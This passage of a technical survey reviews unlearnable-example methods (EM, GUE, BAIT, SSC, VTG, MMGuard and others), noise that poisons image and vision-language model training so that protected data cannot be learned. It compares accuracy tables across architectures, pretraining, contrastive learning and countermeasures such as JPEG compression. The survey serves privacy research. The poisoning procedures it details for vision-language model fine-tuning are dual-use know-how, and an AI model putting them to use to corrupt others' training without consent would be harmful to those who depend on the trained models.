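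The LSP results are a useful control because LSP uses no surrogate network that could differ from the trainer's. Accuracy still rises by four to six points when the trainer switches from the ResNet-18 to another network, so differences of that size are evidently normal between networks. EM noise even worked better on the four new networks than on the ResNet-18 that produced it.

A trainer who only switched between these four networks would have gained almost no accuracy. Converting the EM-protected images to greyscale before training raised the accuracy of all four to between 77% and 86%.

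### Separating mismatch from resistance

In their main comparison on CIFAR-10, Cai and colleagues use each of five networks as both surrogate and target. In a separate test, they use ResNet-18 noise throughout. The next table gives clean test accuracy first with noise from the target network itself (matched), then with ResNet-18 noise. PUE stands for provably unlearnable examples. The table omits EM because several of its matched figures again coincide with those of Huang and colleagues, who used ResNet-18 noise.

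| Method | ResNet-50 (%) | VGG-11 (%) | DenseNet-121 (%) | ViT (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Transferable UE | 12.17 / 13.41 | 17.45 / 26.29 | 15.51 / 17.39 | 15.29 / 26.29 |
| GUE | 12.84 / 12.97 | 13.64 / 13.72 | 12.15 / 13.71 | 12.75 / 16.77 |
| PUE | 10.00 / 12.57 | 26.38 / 27.71 | 10.31 / 14.04 | 19.43 / 20.07 |
| FUSE | 9.54 / 11.39 | 10.17 / 11.67 | 10.09 / 11.95 | 10.07 / 10.87 |

Mismatch costs some protection in all 16 cases, but in 14 of them the cost is about four points or less. Both exceptions belong to Transferable UE, which loses 8.84 points on VGG-11 and 11.00 on the ViT. (Its two transfer scores are both exactly 26.29%, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

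PUE noise holds a ResNet-18 to 10.62% accuracy, and switching to VGG-11 gains the trainer 17.09 points. Only 1.33 of those points come from the mismatch between the protector's architecture and the trainer's. The other 15.76 remain even when the protector designs the noise on VGG-11. A better guess about the trainer's architecture would therefore have helped the protector very little. Switching to GUE or FUSE would have helped more, since both hold VGG-11 below 14%.

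### Vision transformers and other designs

Vision transformers are a harder test because, unlike convolutional networks, they can relate distant parts of an image from the first layer. Qin and colleagues later added two transformers to APBench, ViT-small and CaiT-small (a ViT variant designed to work with many more layers), to cover cases where the protector does not know the trainer's model. The published version, *APBench* (2024), still concludes that existing protections are badly inadequate for privacy. In the original experiments, countermeasures damaged the protections far more than changes of architecture did.

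Cai and colleagues tested noise generated with ResNet-18 on ViT, Swin-T, ConvNeXt and MLP-Mixer models. Swin-T is a transformer that computes attention within local windows. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with features borrowed from transformers, and MLP-Mixer uses neither convolution across the image nor attention.

| Method | ViT (%) | Swin-T (%) | ConvNeXt (%) | MLP-Mixer (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
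| EM | 24.37 | 24.22 | 15.39 | 11.71 |
| Transferable UE | 26.29 | 49.79 | 15.35 | 16.46 |
| GUE | 16.77 | 18.64 | 23.66 | 25.28 |
| PUE | 20.07 | 34.23 | 13.06 | 12.52 |
| FUSE | 10.87 | 15.52 | 10.06 | 10.11 |

The EM result for the ViT agrees with the measurements by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues. However, a ViT learns poorly from a dataset this small and reaches only 72.34% on clean CIFAR-10, so EM removes about 77% of its accuracy above guessing, compared with about 91% for a ResNet-50. VGG-11, a convolutional network, lost about the same share to the sample-wise EM noise of Huang and colleagues, so transformers are not uniquely resistant to noise from a convolutional surrogate.

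Results also differ between transformers. Transferable UE leaves Swin-T with 49.79% accuracy, nearly twice the ViT's. GUE protects better against both transformers than against ConvNeXt or MLP-Mixer. A protector who tested only one transformer could easily choose the wrong method for another. The paper gives no clean accuracy for Swin-T, ConvNeXt or MLP-Mixer, so some of the low scores may be partly because these networks learn CIFAR-10 poorly from scratch.

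The gap is larger on CIFAR-100. The ViT scores 42.14% after clean training and 23.96% after training on LSP images, so it keeps more than half of its accuracy above chance. LSP cuts a ResNet-18's accuracy from 76.27% to 9.00%. Transferable UE, this time with noise made on the ViT itself, leaves the ViT with almost the same accuracy as LSP does. Surrogate mismatch can't explain these losses of protection.

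Few trainers would choose a ViT that scores 72% on clean CIFAR-10 when a ResNet scores 94%. Pretrained weights make transformers more attractive and also change the problem for the protector.

### Fixed patterns

A protector can avoid surrogate mismatch by using no surrogate, as AR does. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues presented AR as noise that works across datasets and architectures, and the APBench results support this for convolutional networks. Accuracy stayed between 11.74% and 13.68% on all five networks, the narrowest range of the four methods tested.

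However, the network described earlier that has no convolutional filters learned almost as well from AR images as from clean ones. AR doesn't use a surrogate model, but its protection still depends on the architecture of the trainer's model.

*Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) describes CUDA, another fixed recipe, which applies a different randomly generated filter to the images in each class. The paper also covers Self-Ensemble Protection, which keeps the surrogate but uses several checkpoints from its training run. The noise then depends less on one set of weights, though all the checkpoints may still share an architecture.

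These patterns take almost no computation to generate, but the protector has to set their strength for each image size. In tests by Qin and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained on LSP-protected images reached 38.52% accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 72.44% after clean training. Ye and colleagues measured only 4.40% with LSP on a similar subset. The difference may come from the limit on noise. APBench, the benchmark by Qin and colleagues, lists a single limit on the total LSP noise in an image. For a 32-by-32 image, that limit allows a typical change of 6 in each pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255. If the same limit applied to 224-by-224 images, the typical change would have been only about 0.85.

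### Modelling very wide networks

Yuan and Wu proposed Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks (NTGA) in 2021. NTGA replaces the trainable surrogate with a mathematical model of a very wide network, so the protector works on the original two-level problem, which EM and TAP avoid.

The method rests on the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one image changes the network's output for another:

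$$K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta)$$

In an ordinary network, $K$ changes as the weights change. As the layers grow wider, each weight has to move less, and in the limit $K$ stays fixed throughout training. The average prediction after training for time $t$ then has a formula. For squared loss, protected images $\tilde X$, labels $Y$ and learning rate $\eta$, it is

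$$\bar f_t(x)=K(x,\tilde X)\,K(\tilde X,\tilde X)^{-1}\left(I-e^{-\eta tK(\tilde X,\tilde X)}\right)Y$$

The protector can use this formula in place of a training run:

1. Add the current noise to the training images and compute $K$ between every pair.
2. Use the formula to predict labels for a separate set of clean images.
3. Calculate how the loss on those clean images would respond to a change in each noisy pixel.
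4. Move the noise in the direction that raises this loss, return any excess to the noise budget, and repeat.

The third step is practical because the formula replaces the weight updates of a training run. It also averages over random starting weights, so the noise does not depend on one particular set of them. The kernel still depends on the general type of network, such as convolutional or fully connected.

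This approach requires a kernel that grows with the square of the dataset size. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the kernel has 2.5 billion entries and takes up about 10 gigabytes in single precision, before any calculation of how those entries change with the noise. Wide-network theory also assumes a fixed kernel, and therefore fixed features, whereas practical networks learn new features as they train.

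NTGA's results are modest by current standards. Qin and colleagues used noise that NTGA's developers had already generated with a convolutional kernel, and a ResNet-18 trained on data with this noise scored 22.76%. Of the other eight protections in the benchmark, all but HYPO did better. Their architecture test does not include NTGA, so it can't show whether the wide-network model improves transfer. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) also finds that several newer protections outperform NTGA, and lists transferability and real-world data among subjects for further research.

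### A generator trained for transfer

Li, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Versatile Transferable Unlearnable Example Generator* that most existing noise is too closely tied to the dataset it was made for. Their generator, VTG, is a network that takes an image and produces noise for it. It is meant to protect images in datasets it has never seen, including those with new styles, classes and resolutions.

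VTG still trains with a surrogate, but widens what the surrogate sees. A component called Adversarial Domain Augmentation transforms the protected images so that they look as if they came from another source. If $C_\mu$ is the transformation and $\delta$ the generator's noise, the surrogate $f_\theta$ learns from both versions:

$$\min_{\theta,\mu}\ L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)+L(f_\theta(C_\mu(x+\delta)),y)$$

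The generator learns to produce noise that lowers the surrogate's loss, as in EM, with a penalty for exceeding the noise budget. A second component, Perturbation-Label Coupling, ties the noise to the class label directly. One encoder turns the noise into a list of numbers and another does the same for each class name. With $S_{i,k}$ as the similarity between the noise on image $i$ and class $k$, the loss over a batch of $B$ images is

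$$L_{\text{PLC}}=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp(S_{i,y_i})}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(S_{i,k})}$$

The loss falls as the noise becomes more similar to its own class name and less similar to the others. The formula compares the label with the noise alone, so training does less to make the generator rely on details of the pictures.

Huang and colleagues had already moved noise between datasets, but they had to match the classes by hand. They made class-wise noise on ImageNet images, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and added it to CIFAR-10, using hummingbird noise for the birds, ox noise for the deer and zebra noise for the horses. A ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 trained on the protected images all ended at around 10% accuracy. VTG doesn't need this matching because it computes noise for each new image in a single pass.

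Li, Cai and colleagues test VTG in five settings:

- **Intra-domain:** the training and test images come from the same distribution, as in the standard test.
- **Cross-domain:** the classes stay the same but the images come from different distributions, for example in another visual style.
- **Cross-task:** both the distribution and the classes change.
- **Cross-space:** the image size changes as well, between 32 by 32 and 224 by 224 pixels.
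- **Cross-architecture:** the trainer uses a different network.

They report chance-level accuracy in the intra-domain and cross-task settings, and continued protection in the other three. The cross-task result is the most surprising, because Perturbation-Label Coupling cannot teach the generator about class names that were absent from its training. Protection there must depend on the generator giving similar noise to images of the same new class and different noise to other classes. This may fail when the classes are closely related.

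Evidence from other generators is mixed. The from-scratch comparison by Li, Xu and colleagues includes 14A, which also aims for one generator that works across datasets. 14A left accuracy between 24.85% and 48.97%, so a general-purpose generator can evidently lose a good deal of protection even on ordinary classification. Neither that comparison nor the one in FUSE includes VTG, although both come from largely the same group, so there is no direct test of whether VTG avoids this loss.

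Most of the computing time for a generator goes into training it. On one data-centre graphics card, Cai and colleagues measured training times of 21 seconds per pass through CIFAR-10 for FUSE's small generator and 321 seconds for GUE's larger one. At 50 passes, FUSE takes about 18 minutes to train. Protecting all 50,000 images then takes about 0.2 seconds with FUSE and 10 seconds with GUE. A platform could easily train its own generator, but an individual would probably need someone else to train and distribute one. Anyone training a model on the protected images could then obtain the same generator and use it to make matched pairs of clean and protected images for studying the noise.

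## Starting from a pretrained model

Most people who need an image classifier download a network already trained on a large collection such as ImageNet rather than train one from random weights. They replace its last layer with a new one for their own classes and continue training on their own images, which is called fine-tuning. They can update every weight (full fine-tuning), freeze some of the layers, or freeze everything except the new last layer.

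A pretrained network already computes features that tell objects apart, so training can quickly lower the loss by using those features as well as the shortcut. In the earlier worked example, if pretraining made the signal input as large as the shortcut, each would supply half of the score and clean accuracy would be 93% instead of 52%.

### Full fine-tuning

Li, Xu and colleagues measured how much protection remains when the trainer starts from ImageNet weights and updates all of them. They generated the noise on the same architecture the trainer used, with the usual budget of 8/255, and averaged the results over five runs. The next table gives a ResNet-18's clean test accuracy for each protection method, including their own, BAIT.

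| Training data | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | SVHN (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 84.10 | 55.73 | 90.96 |
| EM | 61.82 | 55.53 | 37.55 |
| REM | 74.46 | 55.22 | 76.45 |
| Transferable UE | 82.72 | 55.20 | 41.15 |
| LSP | 54.20 | 36.98 | 38.91 |
| GUE | 23.17 | 54.09 | 39.68 |
| 14A | 65.70 | 33.67 | 81.47 |
| BAIT | 14.40 | 20.77 | 14.37 |

When the same network started from random weights, EM, REM, Transferable UE, LSP and GUE all kept its CIFAR-10 accuracy below 17%. After pretraining, the network kept 70% of its above-chance accuracy under EM, and Transferable UE had almost no effect. GUE protected the data better, but how well it worked depended on the network. Accuracy with GUE was 45.77% on a pretrained VGG-11 and above 71% on a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, even though the noise came from the matching architecture each time. On CIFAR-100, GUE had almost no effect on the ResNet-18.

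Four of the older methods did better on SVHN, where they held accuracy to about 40%. ImageNet contains little that resembles a cropped house number, so features learned from it presumably help less there. REM and 14A do not fit this explanation, because both left accuracy above 76%.

### The role of the pretrained weights

To check that the pretrained weights were responsible, Li and colleagues replaced them with random weights, one block at a time, in the four main blocks of the ResNet-18. They trained each resulting network on protected images. Accuracy on clean test images fell steadily as fewer pretrained blocks remained.

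They also added up how far the weights moved during training. In a network with random starting weights, they moved much less on EM images than on clean ones, as expected if the noise quickly brought the loss close to zero. In the pretrained network, they moved about as far on both. Movement alone does not show what a network has learned, but the pretrained network's accuracy on clean test images rose along with its accuracy on the training images, so it was learning to recognise objects.

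Making the noise with a pretrained surrogate barely helps EM on CIFAR-10, where accuracy falls from 61.82% to 59.84%, and it does nothing for Transferable UE. It helps REM more, with accuracy falling from 74.46% to 56.08%, but the trainer still gets a usable model.

EM probably gains so little because a pretrained surrogate already recognises much of what is in the pictures, so the noise has little loss left to reduce.

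### How BAIT makes its noise

BAIT (Binding Artificial perturbations to Incorrect Targets) gives the noise a harder job by requiring it to produce a wrong label. It uses one noise pattern per class. For a picture $x^i$ of class $i$ and a different class $j$, the method solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^j),y^j)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),y^i)\big]$$

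The inner problem, on the right, simulates the trainer's learning process. It adds to each image the noise for that image's class and trains the surrogate to predict the true label. The outer problem adds the noise for class $j$ to an image of class $i$ and optimizes that noise so that the surrogate predicts $j$.

Suppose the protector wants a pretrained network to classify a picture of a cat as "truck". The features the network recognises in the picture all count against that answer, so the noise succeeds only if it outweighs those features. The protector then adds this noise to pictures of trucks, where it gives the trainer's network a stronger cue than the truck itself. The protector uses the wrong labels only to design the noise, and the released images keep their true labels.

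BAIT approximates the two problems by looking one training step ahead:

1. Copy the surrogate and train the copy for one step on images that carry their own class's noise and their true labels.
2. Put another class's noise on each image and measure the updated copy's loss on that other class's label.
3. Change the noise to lower this loss.
4. Train the original surrogate for one step with the new noise and the true labels, then start again.

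Because of the look-ahead, the noise has to work on the surrogate after the trainer's next step, which gives the surrogate another chance to learn the true labels.

BAIT makes the wrong labels harder in three stages. It first uses the wrong class with the highest probability under the surrogate, then a random wrong class, and finally the class with the lowest probability. On CIFAR-10, noise from the first stage alone reduces accuracy to 23.68%, the first two stages reduce it to 20.60%, and all three reduce it to 14.40%. Each stage adds 30 passes through the data, so some of the improvement may come from longer optimisation.

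A pretrained surrogate matters less than the wrong-label objective. BAIT reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 22.83% with a randomly initialized surrogate and to 20.77% with a pretrained one.

The protection is much weaker on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. A model with 14.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gets 10%, keeps only 6% of its accuracy above guessing. On CIFAR-100, where guessing gets 1%, a model with 20.77% accuracy keeps 36%, and a pretrained ResNet-50 with 28.02% accuracy keeps 45%.

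### BAIT against other networks and countermeasures

In practice the protector will not know which pretrained weights the trainer has. Li and colleagues made BAIT noise for CIFAR-10 with an ImageNet surrogate and tested it on a network pretrained on CIFAR-100. Accuracy was 20.58%, compared with 48.58% for EM. They also applied noise made on CIFAR-10 to photographs of 102 kinds of flower, where accuracy was 24.91% with BAIT and between 43% and 48% with the older methods. They do not report accuracy for a model trained on clean flower images, so it is unknown how much the noise reduced accuracy.

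Vision transformers resisted the noise more strongly when they were pretrained. Li and colleagues generated noise with a ResNet-18 and tested it on Tiny-ViT, Swin-T and ViT-B/16. BAIT protected the data clearly better than the other methods. Accuracy exceeded 90% on CIFAR-10 with Transferable UE and 80% on CIFAR-100 with GUE. Both figures are higher than the ResNet-18's accuracy after training on clean data, so a trainer can gain more accuracy by switching to a transformer than these two kinds of noise remove.

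JPEG compression discards fine detail, and often much of the noise with it. The next table shows how it affects the pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Lower quality means heavier compression.

| JPEG quality | Clean (%) | EM (%) | LSP (%) | GUE (%) | BAIT (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Uncompressed | 84.10 | 61.82 | 54.20 | 23.17 | 14.40 |
| 90 | 82.64 | 68.22 | 55.47 | 60.94 | 15.91 |
| 50 | 80.03 | 69.91 | 63.48 | 68.39 | 17.12 |
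| 30 | 77.77 | 73.47 | 64.86 | 70.11 | 20.41 |
| 20 | 75.64 | 74.18 | 68.53 | 72.33 | 27.48 |
| 10 | 73.95 | 74.46 | 71.00 | 72.88 | 68.08 |

GUE seems to resist pretraining, but even the lightest compression removes that resistance. BAIT protects images well down to quality 20 but fails at quality 10, where accuracy reaches 68.08%, only about six points below what clean images give at the same quality. Li and colleagues discount this result because compression this heavy visibly damages the images, but a trainer doesn't need the images to look good.

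CutOut and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, barely affected BAIT. MixUp raised accuracy to 21.08%. None of these tests averaged the images of a class to recover the noise, an attack to which class-wise patterns like BAIT's are known to be vulnerable.

A trainer may also have some clean images. Fine-tuning on 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images alone gave 67.57% accuracy. Adding the other 45,000 images raised accuracy to 71.88% when they carried BAIT noise, 77.28% with EM noise and 82.97% with Transferable UE noise. BAIT therefore removes most of the benefit of training on the protected images, but the trainer can still fine-tune a pretrained network to moderate accuracy with only a few clean ones.

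### A low clean baseline

The clean accuracy of 84.10% in these experiments is surprisingly low. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch reaches about 94%, and good pretrained weights should not lower that. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* gives clean accuracies between 90.54% and 95.37% for pretrained ResNet-18s with one or two frozen blocks. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) reached 93.03% by training only the last layer of a ResNet-50.

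Image size is a likely reason. The standard ImageNet version of ResNet-18 halves the width of its input five times, so a 32-pixel image shrinks to a single point before the last layer. Researchers who train on CIFAR-10 from scratch usually modify the first layers to avoid this. Lu and colleagues instead enlarged the images to 224 pixels before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues specify a learning rate of 0.001 but do not mention enlarging the images.

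The fine-tuning also overwrote much of what the network had learned in pretraining. After 60 passes through clean CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy had dropped by 55 points. Fine-tuning on BAIT images caused almost exactly the same drop.

The low baseline is a weak defense of the older methods, EM and REM, because even this weak recipe recovered most of the accuracy they were supposed to remove. BAIT's figures are less certain, because a better recipe might overcome more of its protection. Enlarging the images and preserving more of the pretrained features would improve the model and might also make it less sensitive to the noise. But enlarging the images also stretches the noise, so the outcome is hard to predict without a test.

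Li and colleagues froze one block of the pretrained network at a time, never the whole network, and did not use adversarial training. Freezing the first or second block raised accuracy for several methods, sharply for GUE, while BAIT remained fairly effective. Freezing a later block lowered accuracy, perhaps because training then had to fit the noise by changing the early layers.

When Lu and colleagues froze everything except the last layer, EM became much less effective, even though they made the noise with the same frozen network. Other kinds of poisoning can still work on a frozen network. In another experiment, they calculated which features would mislead the last layer, then altered images to produce those features. Adding 1,500 such images to the 50,000 clean ones cut accuracy from 93.03% to 71.50%. That attack requires the exact pretrained weights, and about a tenth of the altered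 images had abnormally large pixel values, which a trainer could detect.

### Freezing the early layers

*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (May 2026) examines training with part of a pretrained ResNet-18 frozen. The table below shows clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 depending on which block is frozen.

| Frozen blocks | Clean (%) | EM (%) | NTGA (%) | REM (%) | AR (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
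| None, trained from scratch | 93.40 | 18.47 | 11.83 | 17.25 | 13.91 |
| 3 and 4 | 93.42 | 43.15 | 14.57 | 24.83 | 12.41 |
| 1 | 95.21 | 55.48 | 29.34 | 29.38 | 33.61 |
| 1 and 2 | 90.54 | 64.93 | 67.12 | 45.76 | 79.27 |

The protected scores in the first row are identical to the paper's results for random starting weights, so this table has no figures for full fine-tuning. It still shows that the early layers matter most. The contrast is sharpest for AR, which works fully when the trainer freezes the last two blocks and hardly at all when the trainer freezes the first two. Frozen early filters presumably cannot adapt to detect its pixel-by-pixel rule.

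The paper attributes the effect to semantic filtering. Natural images have most of their energy in broad shapes, while the noise is relatively stronger in fine detail. Early filters trained on natural images respond mainly to broad shapes, so little of the noise passes through them. In the frozen blocks, the features of a clean image and its protected copy had a cosine similarity above 0.98, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The comparison by Li and colleagues fits this account, since LSP, which uses coarse patches, protected better than EM and REM on both CIFAR datasets.

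Some of the noise could remain despite the high similarity. At 0.98, the features can still differ by about a fifth of their size, and later layers could use even a small difference if it were consistent within a class. A second experiment gives more direct support. The team pretrained networks with small extra classifiers attached to the early layers, which forces those layers to represent the objects more clearly. At the strongest setting, a network pretrained this way reached 80.57% on EM images.

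Noise made with a pretrained surrogate can still work when the trainer freezes layers, if the protector knows the exact weights the trainer starts from. It worked best when the surrogate's first block was kept frozen while the noise was made. The trained model's accuracy was then between 10.28% and 28.19%, depending on which layers the trainer updated. When the trainer started from other pretrained weights, including other versions of ImageNet weights, accuracy rose to 45% or more.

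Shallow Semantic Camouflage (SSC), the paper's remedy, is meant to depend less on one set of weights. It adds a term to the loss used to train the surrogate:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i L(f'(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i)+\lambda\big\|G(g_\theta(x_i+\delta_i))-G(g_{\text{ref}}(x_i))\big\|_F^2$$

$g_\theta$ and $g_{\text{ref}}$ are the early parts of the surrogate and a frozen reference network, respectively. $G$ computes a Gram matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of feature channels is active together, which captures texture but not position. The added term penalises differences between the surrogate's early response to a protected image and the reference network's response to the clean one.

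After training the surrogate for a few steps with this loss, SSC changes the noise to lower the ordinary classification loss, as EM does, and returns the surrogate to its earlier weights. The added term affects the noise only indirectly, by shaping the surrogate's early layers so that the noise has to work through features like those of a pretrained network.

SSC gave the strongest protection on CIFAR-10 when training started from an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 with frozen early layers. It limited accuracy to 32.96%, compared with 46.88% for the best of seven other methods. With VTG, the generator trained for transfer, accuracy reached 63.51%, although VTG had limited the same network to 16.58% when training started from scratch. SSC also gave the strongest protection on CIFAR-100 (24.39%) and Tiny ImageNet (31.56%), but these accuracies are far above the 1% and 0.5% expected from guessing.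 With noise made using a ResNet-18, a pretrained VGG-11 reached 42.17% on CIFAR-10, and the network with the strongest extra pretraining reached 55.29%.

The SSC and BAIT papers don't compare their methods with each other. BAIT has the lower scores, which suggests stronger protection, but its tests used full fine-tuning and a weaker clean baseline, so the published results don't show which method protects better.

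### Changing the captions for vision-language models

A large vision-language model takes a picture and some text and writes an answer. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, and a connecting layer converts them into a form usable by a language model, which generates the answer piece by piece. Trainers usually fine-tune an existing model, often with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

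In *The Pen Is Mightier Than the Pixel*, Yi, Zong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a person's photographs could be protected from such fine-tuning. They added photographs of Donald Trump to a general set of captioned images, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model LLaVA-1.5, and asked it to identify Trump in 200 test pictures. The model succeeded 96.5% of the time after training on 50 clean photographs of him, 97% when those photographs carried EM noise, and 97.5% when they carried TAP noise. TAP noise had some effect when there were only ten photographs, lowering accuracy from 87.5% to 64%.

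Their own method, Natural Textual Unlearnable Examples (NTUE), leaves the images unchanged and uses a language model to rewrite the captions. In the stronger version, the captions of Trump's photographs name Joe Biden instead of Trump. Twenty photographs captioned this way reduced identification to 0%. In a test with other celebrities, 70 rewritten captions reduced it to 0% for 10 of 11 pairs of people. Image noise alone left accuracy between 98.6% and 100% in the same test, so the model evidently learned the names from the noisy photographs.

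NTUE fits the term "unlearnable example" only loosely, because it changes the caption, which the model learns to produce. This is close to changing the label, and a model that has only seen Trump's face with Biden's name is unlikely to answer "Trump". The method could still help someone who publishes their own captions, but a trainer who replaces those captions with generated ones would remove the protection.

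### Protecting pictures and questions together

*To See is Not to Learn* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents MMGuard, a method that protects sets of pictures, questions and answers. It adds noise to each picture and a short trigger of ordinary words to each question, but leaves the answers unchanged. The noise and the trigger have to work together, because a model can often learn the answer from whichever input remains clean.

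MMGuard makes the image noise in small steps, as EM does, with a budget of 8/255. A trigger is made of whole words, which cannot change in small steps, so MMGuard uses the gradient to shortlist words that should lower the loss, runs the surrogate on each, and keeps the best one. Between rounds, it briefly fine-tunes the surrogate on the protected data to imitate the trainer.

MMGuard also tries to control which parts of the input the model relies on. Language models generate each piece of an answer by giving different amounts of attention to the earlier pieces of text and image. If $\bar A_k(S)$ is the distribution of attention from a set of pieces $S$ in layer $k$, and $U_R$ spreads attention evenly over a target set $R$, the added loss is

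$$\ell(S,R)=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U_R\,\|\,\bar A_k(S)\big)$$

where $K$ is the set of layers used and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are. The first version of MMGuard applies this loss three times. It directs attention from the answer to the trigger, from the answer to the noisiest image patches, and from the trigger to those patches. A second version only pushes the answer's attention away from its pattern on clean data.

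Zhao and colleagues prove that a model whose answers depend on the trigger in this way must change its attention when the trigger is missing. But the trainer does not use the added loss, and the theorem does not establish whether ordinary fine-tuning produces that dependence. For image patches, the proof also treats the noisy patches as absent from a clean picture, although the same patches are still there without the noise and can receive attention.

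In the most realistic test, the protector used two surrogates, Qwen3-VL-4B and MiniCPM-V-4, and the trainer fine-tuned one of five models from other families. The next table gives examples for the first version of MMGuard on general visual reasoning (MMStar) and on questions about text in photographs (TextVQA), scanned documents (DocVQA) and everyday scenes (RealWorldQA).

| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning (%) | After clean data (%) | After protected data (%) |
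|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3, TextVQA | 54.5 | 83.0 | 75.5 |
| Gemma 3, DocVQA | 51.0 | 67.0 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, MMStar | 49.7 | 60.7 | 56.3 |
| InternVL3.5, RealWorldQA | 54.9 | 60.8 | 54.9 |

MMGuard lowered the trained model's accuracy by a few points in each case. Gemma 3 kept about three quarters of its improvement on TextVQA, while InternVL3.5 lost all of its improvement on RealWorldQA. The test sets are small, and InternVL3.5's drop of 5.9 points is only nine questions out of 153. But chance is unlikely to explain the drops, because accuracy fell for every combination of model and dataset. Image noise alone was less reliable, and Llama 3.2 Vision did 4.8 points better on RealWorldQA with noisy images than with clean ones.

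Protection was stronger when the trainer used the surrogate itself, and often removed the whole benefit of fine-tuning. It also persisted when the trainer replaced LoRA with other recipes, including full fine-tuning. Adversarial training closed the gap on RealWorldQA, but lowered scores by about 28 points even on clean data. Cleaning both the pictures and the text worked better for the trainer, reducing the gap to less than four points on the three datasets tested.

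The trigger also makes the questions read oddly. Three people and three language models rated their naturalness on a scale from 1 to 3, and the trigger lowered the average from 2.86 to 2.00. Generating the protection took about three seconds per example on four data-centre graphics cards, which is manageable for a small collection but would take a lot of computing time for a platform with millions of pictures.

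## Learning without labels, or with different labels

So far, the trainer has used the labels that came with the images. But a trainer can also learn from the images alone, or replace the labels with new ones. Noise designed as a shortcut to the original labels may then no longer work as a shortcut.

### How contrastive learning works

Contrastive learning trains a network to match two altered views of the same picture. SimCLR, a widely used version, works like this:

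1. Make two copies of each image, then randomly crop, flip and recolour each copy, sometimes turning it grey.
2. Run every copy through the network to get its features.
3. Adjust the network so that two views of one image get similar features and views of different images get different ones.
4. Freeze the network and train a linear classifier on its features, using labelled images.

If $z$ and $z^+$ are the features of two views of one image, scaled to length 1, and $z_k$ are the features of views of other images, the loss in step 3 is

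$$\ell=-\log\frac{\exp(z\cdot z^+/\tau)}{\exp(z\cdot z^+/\tau)+\sum_k\exp(z\cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that controls how much the most similar images count. MoCo uses a similar loss, while BYOL and SimSiam only pull matching views together. Labels play no part until step 4.

A trainer who takes this route loses little accuracy. Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images with each of these four algorithms and got accuracies between 90.7% and 92.3%, compared with 95.5% for supervised training.

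### Why noise tied to labels fails

Ren, Xu and colleagues (2022) found in *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* that EM noise cut the accuracy of a supervised ResNet-18 from 93.79% to 14.74%, but lowered accuracy with SimCLR only from 90.04% to 89.79%. Wang and colleagues tried ten kinds of noise made for supervised training, including REM, LSP, AR and GUE, and SimCLR reached at least 86.1% accuracy with each.

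One explanation is that a class pattern doesn't help with step 3. Other images of the class carry a similar pattern, so the network still has to use the picture to find the matching view. Another explanation is that the cropping and recolouring in step 1 damage the noise.

The damage that altering the images does to the perturbations seems to matter a good deal. *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (Liu, Backes and Zhang, 2023) tested supervised contrastive learning (SupCL), which also alters the images but treats all images with the same label as matches. A pattern shared by a class should be an ideal shortcut for SupCL, yet it reached 86.80% accuracy after training on EM images. Greyscale conversion also defeated EM under ordinary supervised training.

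TAP is an exception. Its class-targeted noise held SimCLR to 48.4% and its untargeted noise to 41.5%. TAP's wrong-class features may survive the alterations better than an arbitrary pattern does.

Wang and colleagues relate these differences to two properties of the trained feature extractor $g$:

$$A(D)=\mathbb{E}\,\|g(\pi(x))-g(\tau(x))\|_2^2,\qquad U(D)=\log\mathbb{E}\,e^{-2\|g(\pi(x))-g(\tau(z))\|_2^2}$$

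Here $\pi$ and $\tau$ are random alterations, and $x$ and $z$ are independently drawn images. $A$ is low when two altered versions of an image get similar features, and $U$ is low when the features of different images are well spread out. If both are much higher on clean images than on protected ones, the network handles the two kinds of image differently, so a classifier fitted to protected images is unlikely to work on clean ones.

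Across 16 kinds of noise, SimCLR's accuracy had a correlation of −0.82 with the gap in $A$ and −0.88 with the gap in $U$. Most of this correlation comes from the difference between the ten kinds that fail and the six that work. Among those six, the correlations calculated from the published figures are only −0.61 and −0.17, so the gaps are poor predictors of which of the six works best.

Models such as CLIP are trained on captions, so there are no classes to assign patterns to. *Multimodal Unlearnable Examples* (2024) points out that surrogate-free methods designed for classification cannot generate image noise in this setting. EM can, but it protects the data only weakly.

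### The opposite failure

Contrastive Poisoning, an earlier method, adapts EM to contrastive learning by choosing noise that lowers the contrastive loss. The noise makes the two views of an image easy to match, but nothing links it to the image's class. In tests by Wang and colleagues, noise made with SimCLR limited SimCLR to 38.7% accuracy, while a supervised network trained on the same images reached 94.5%.

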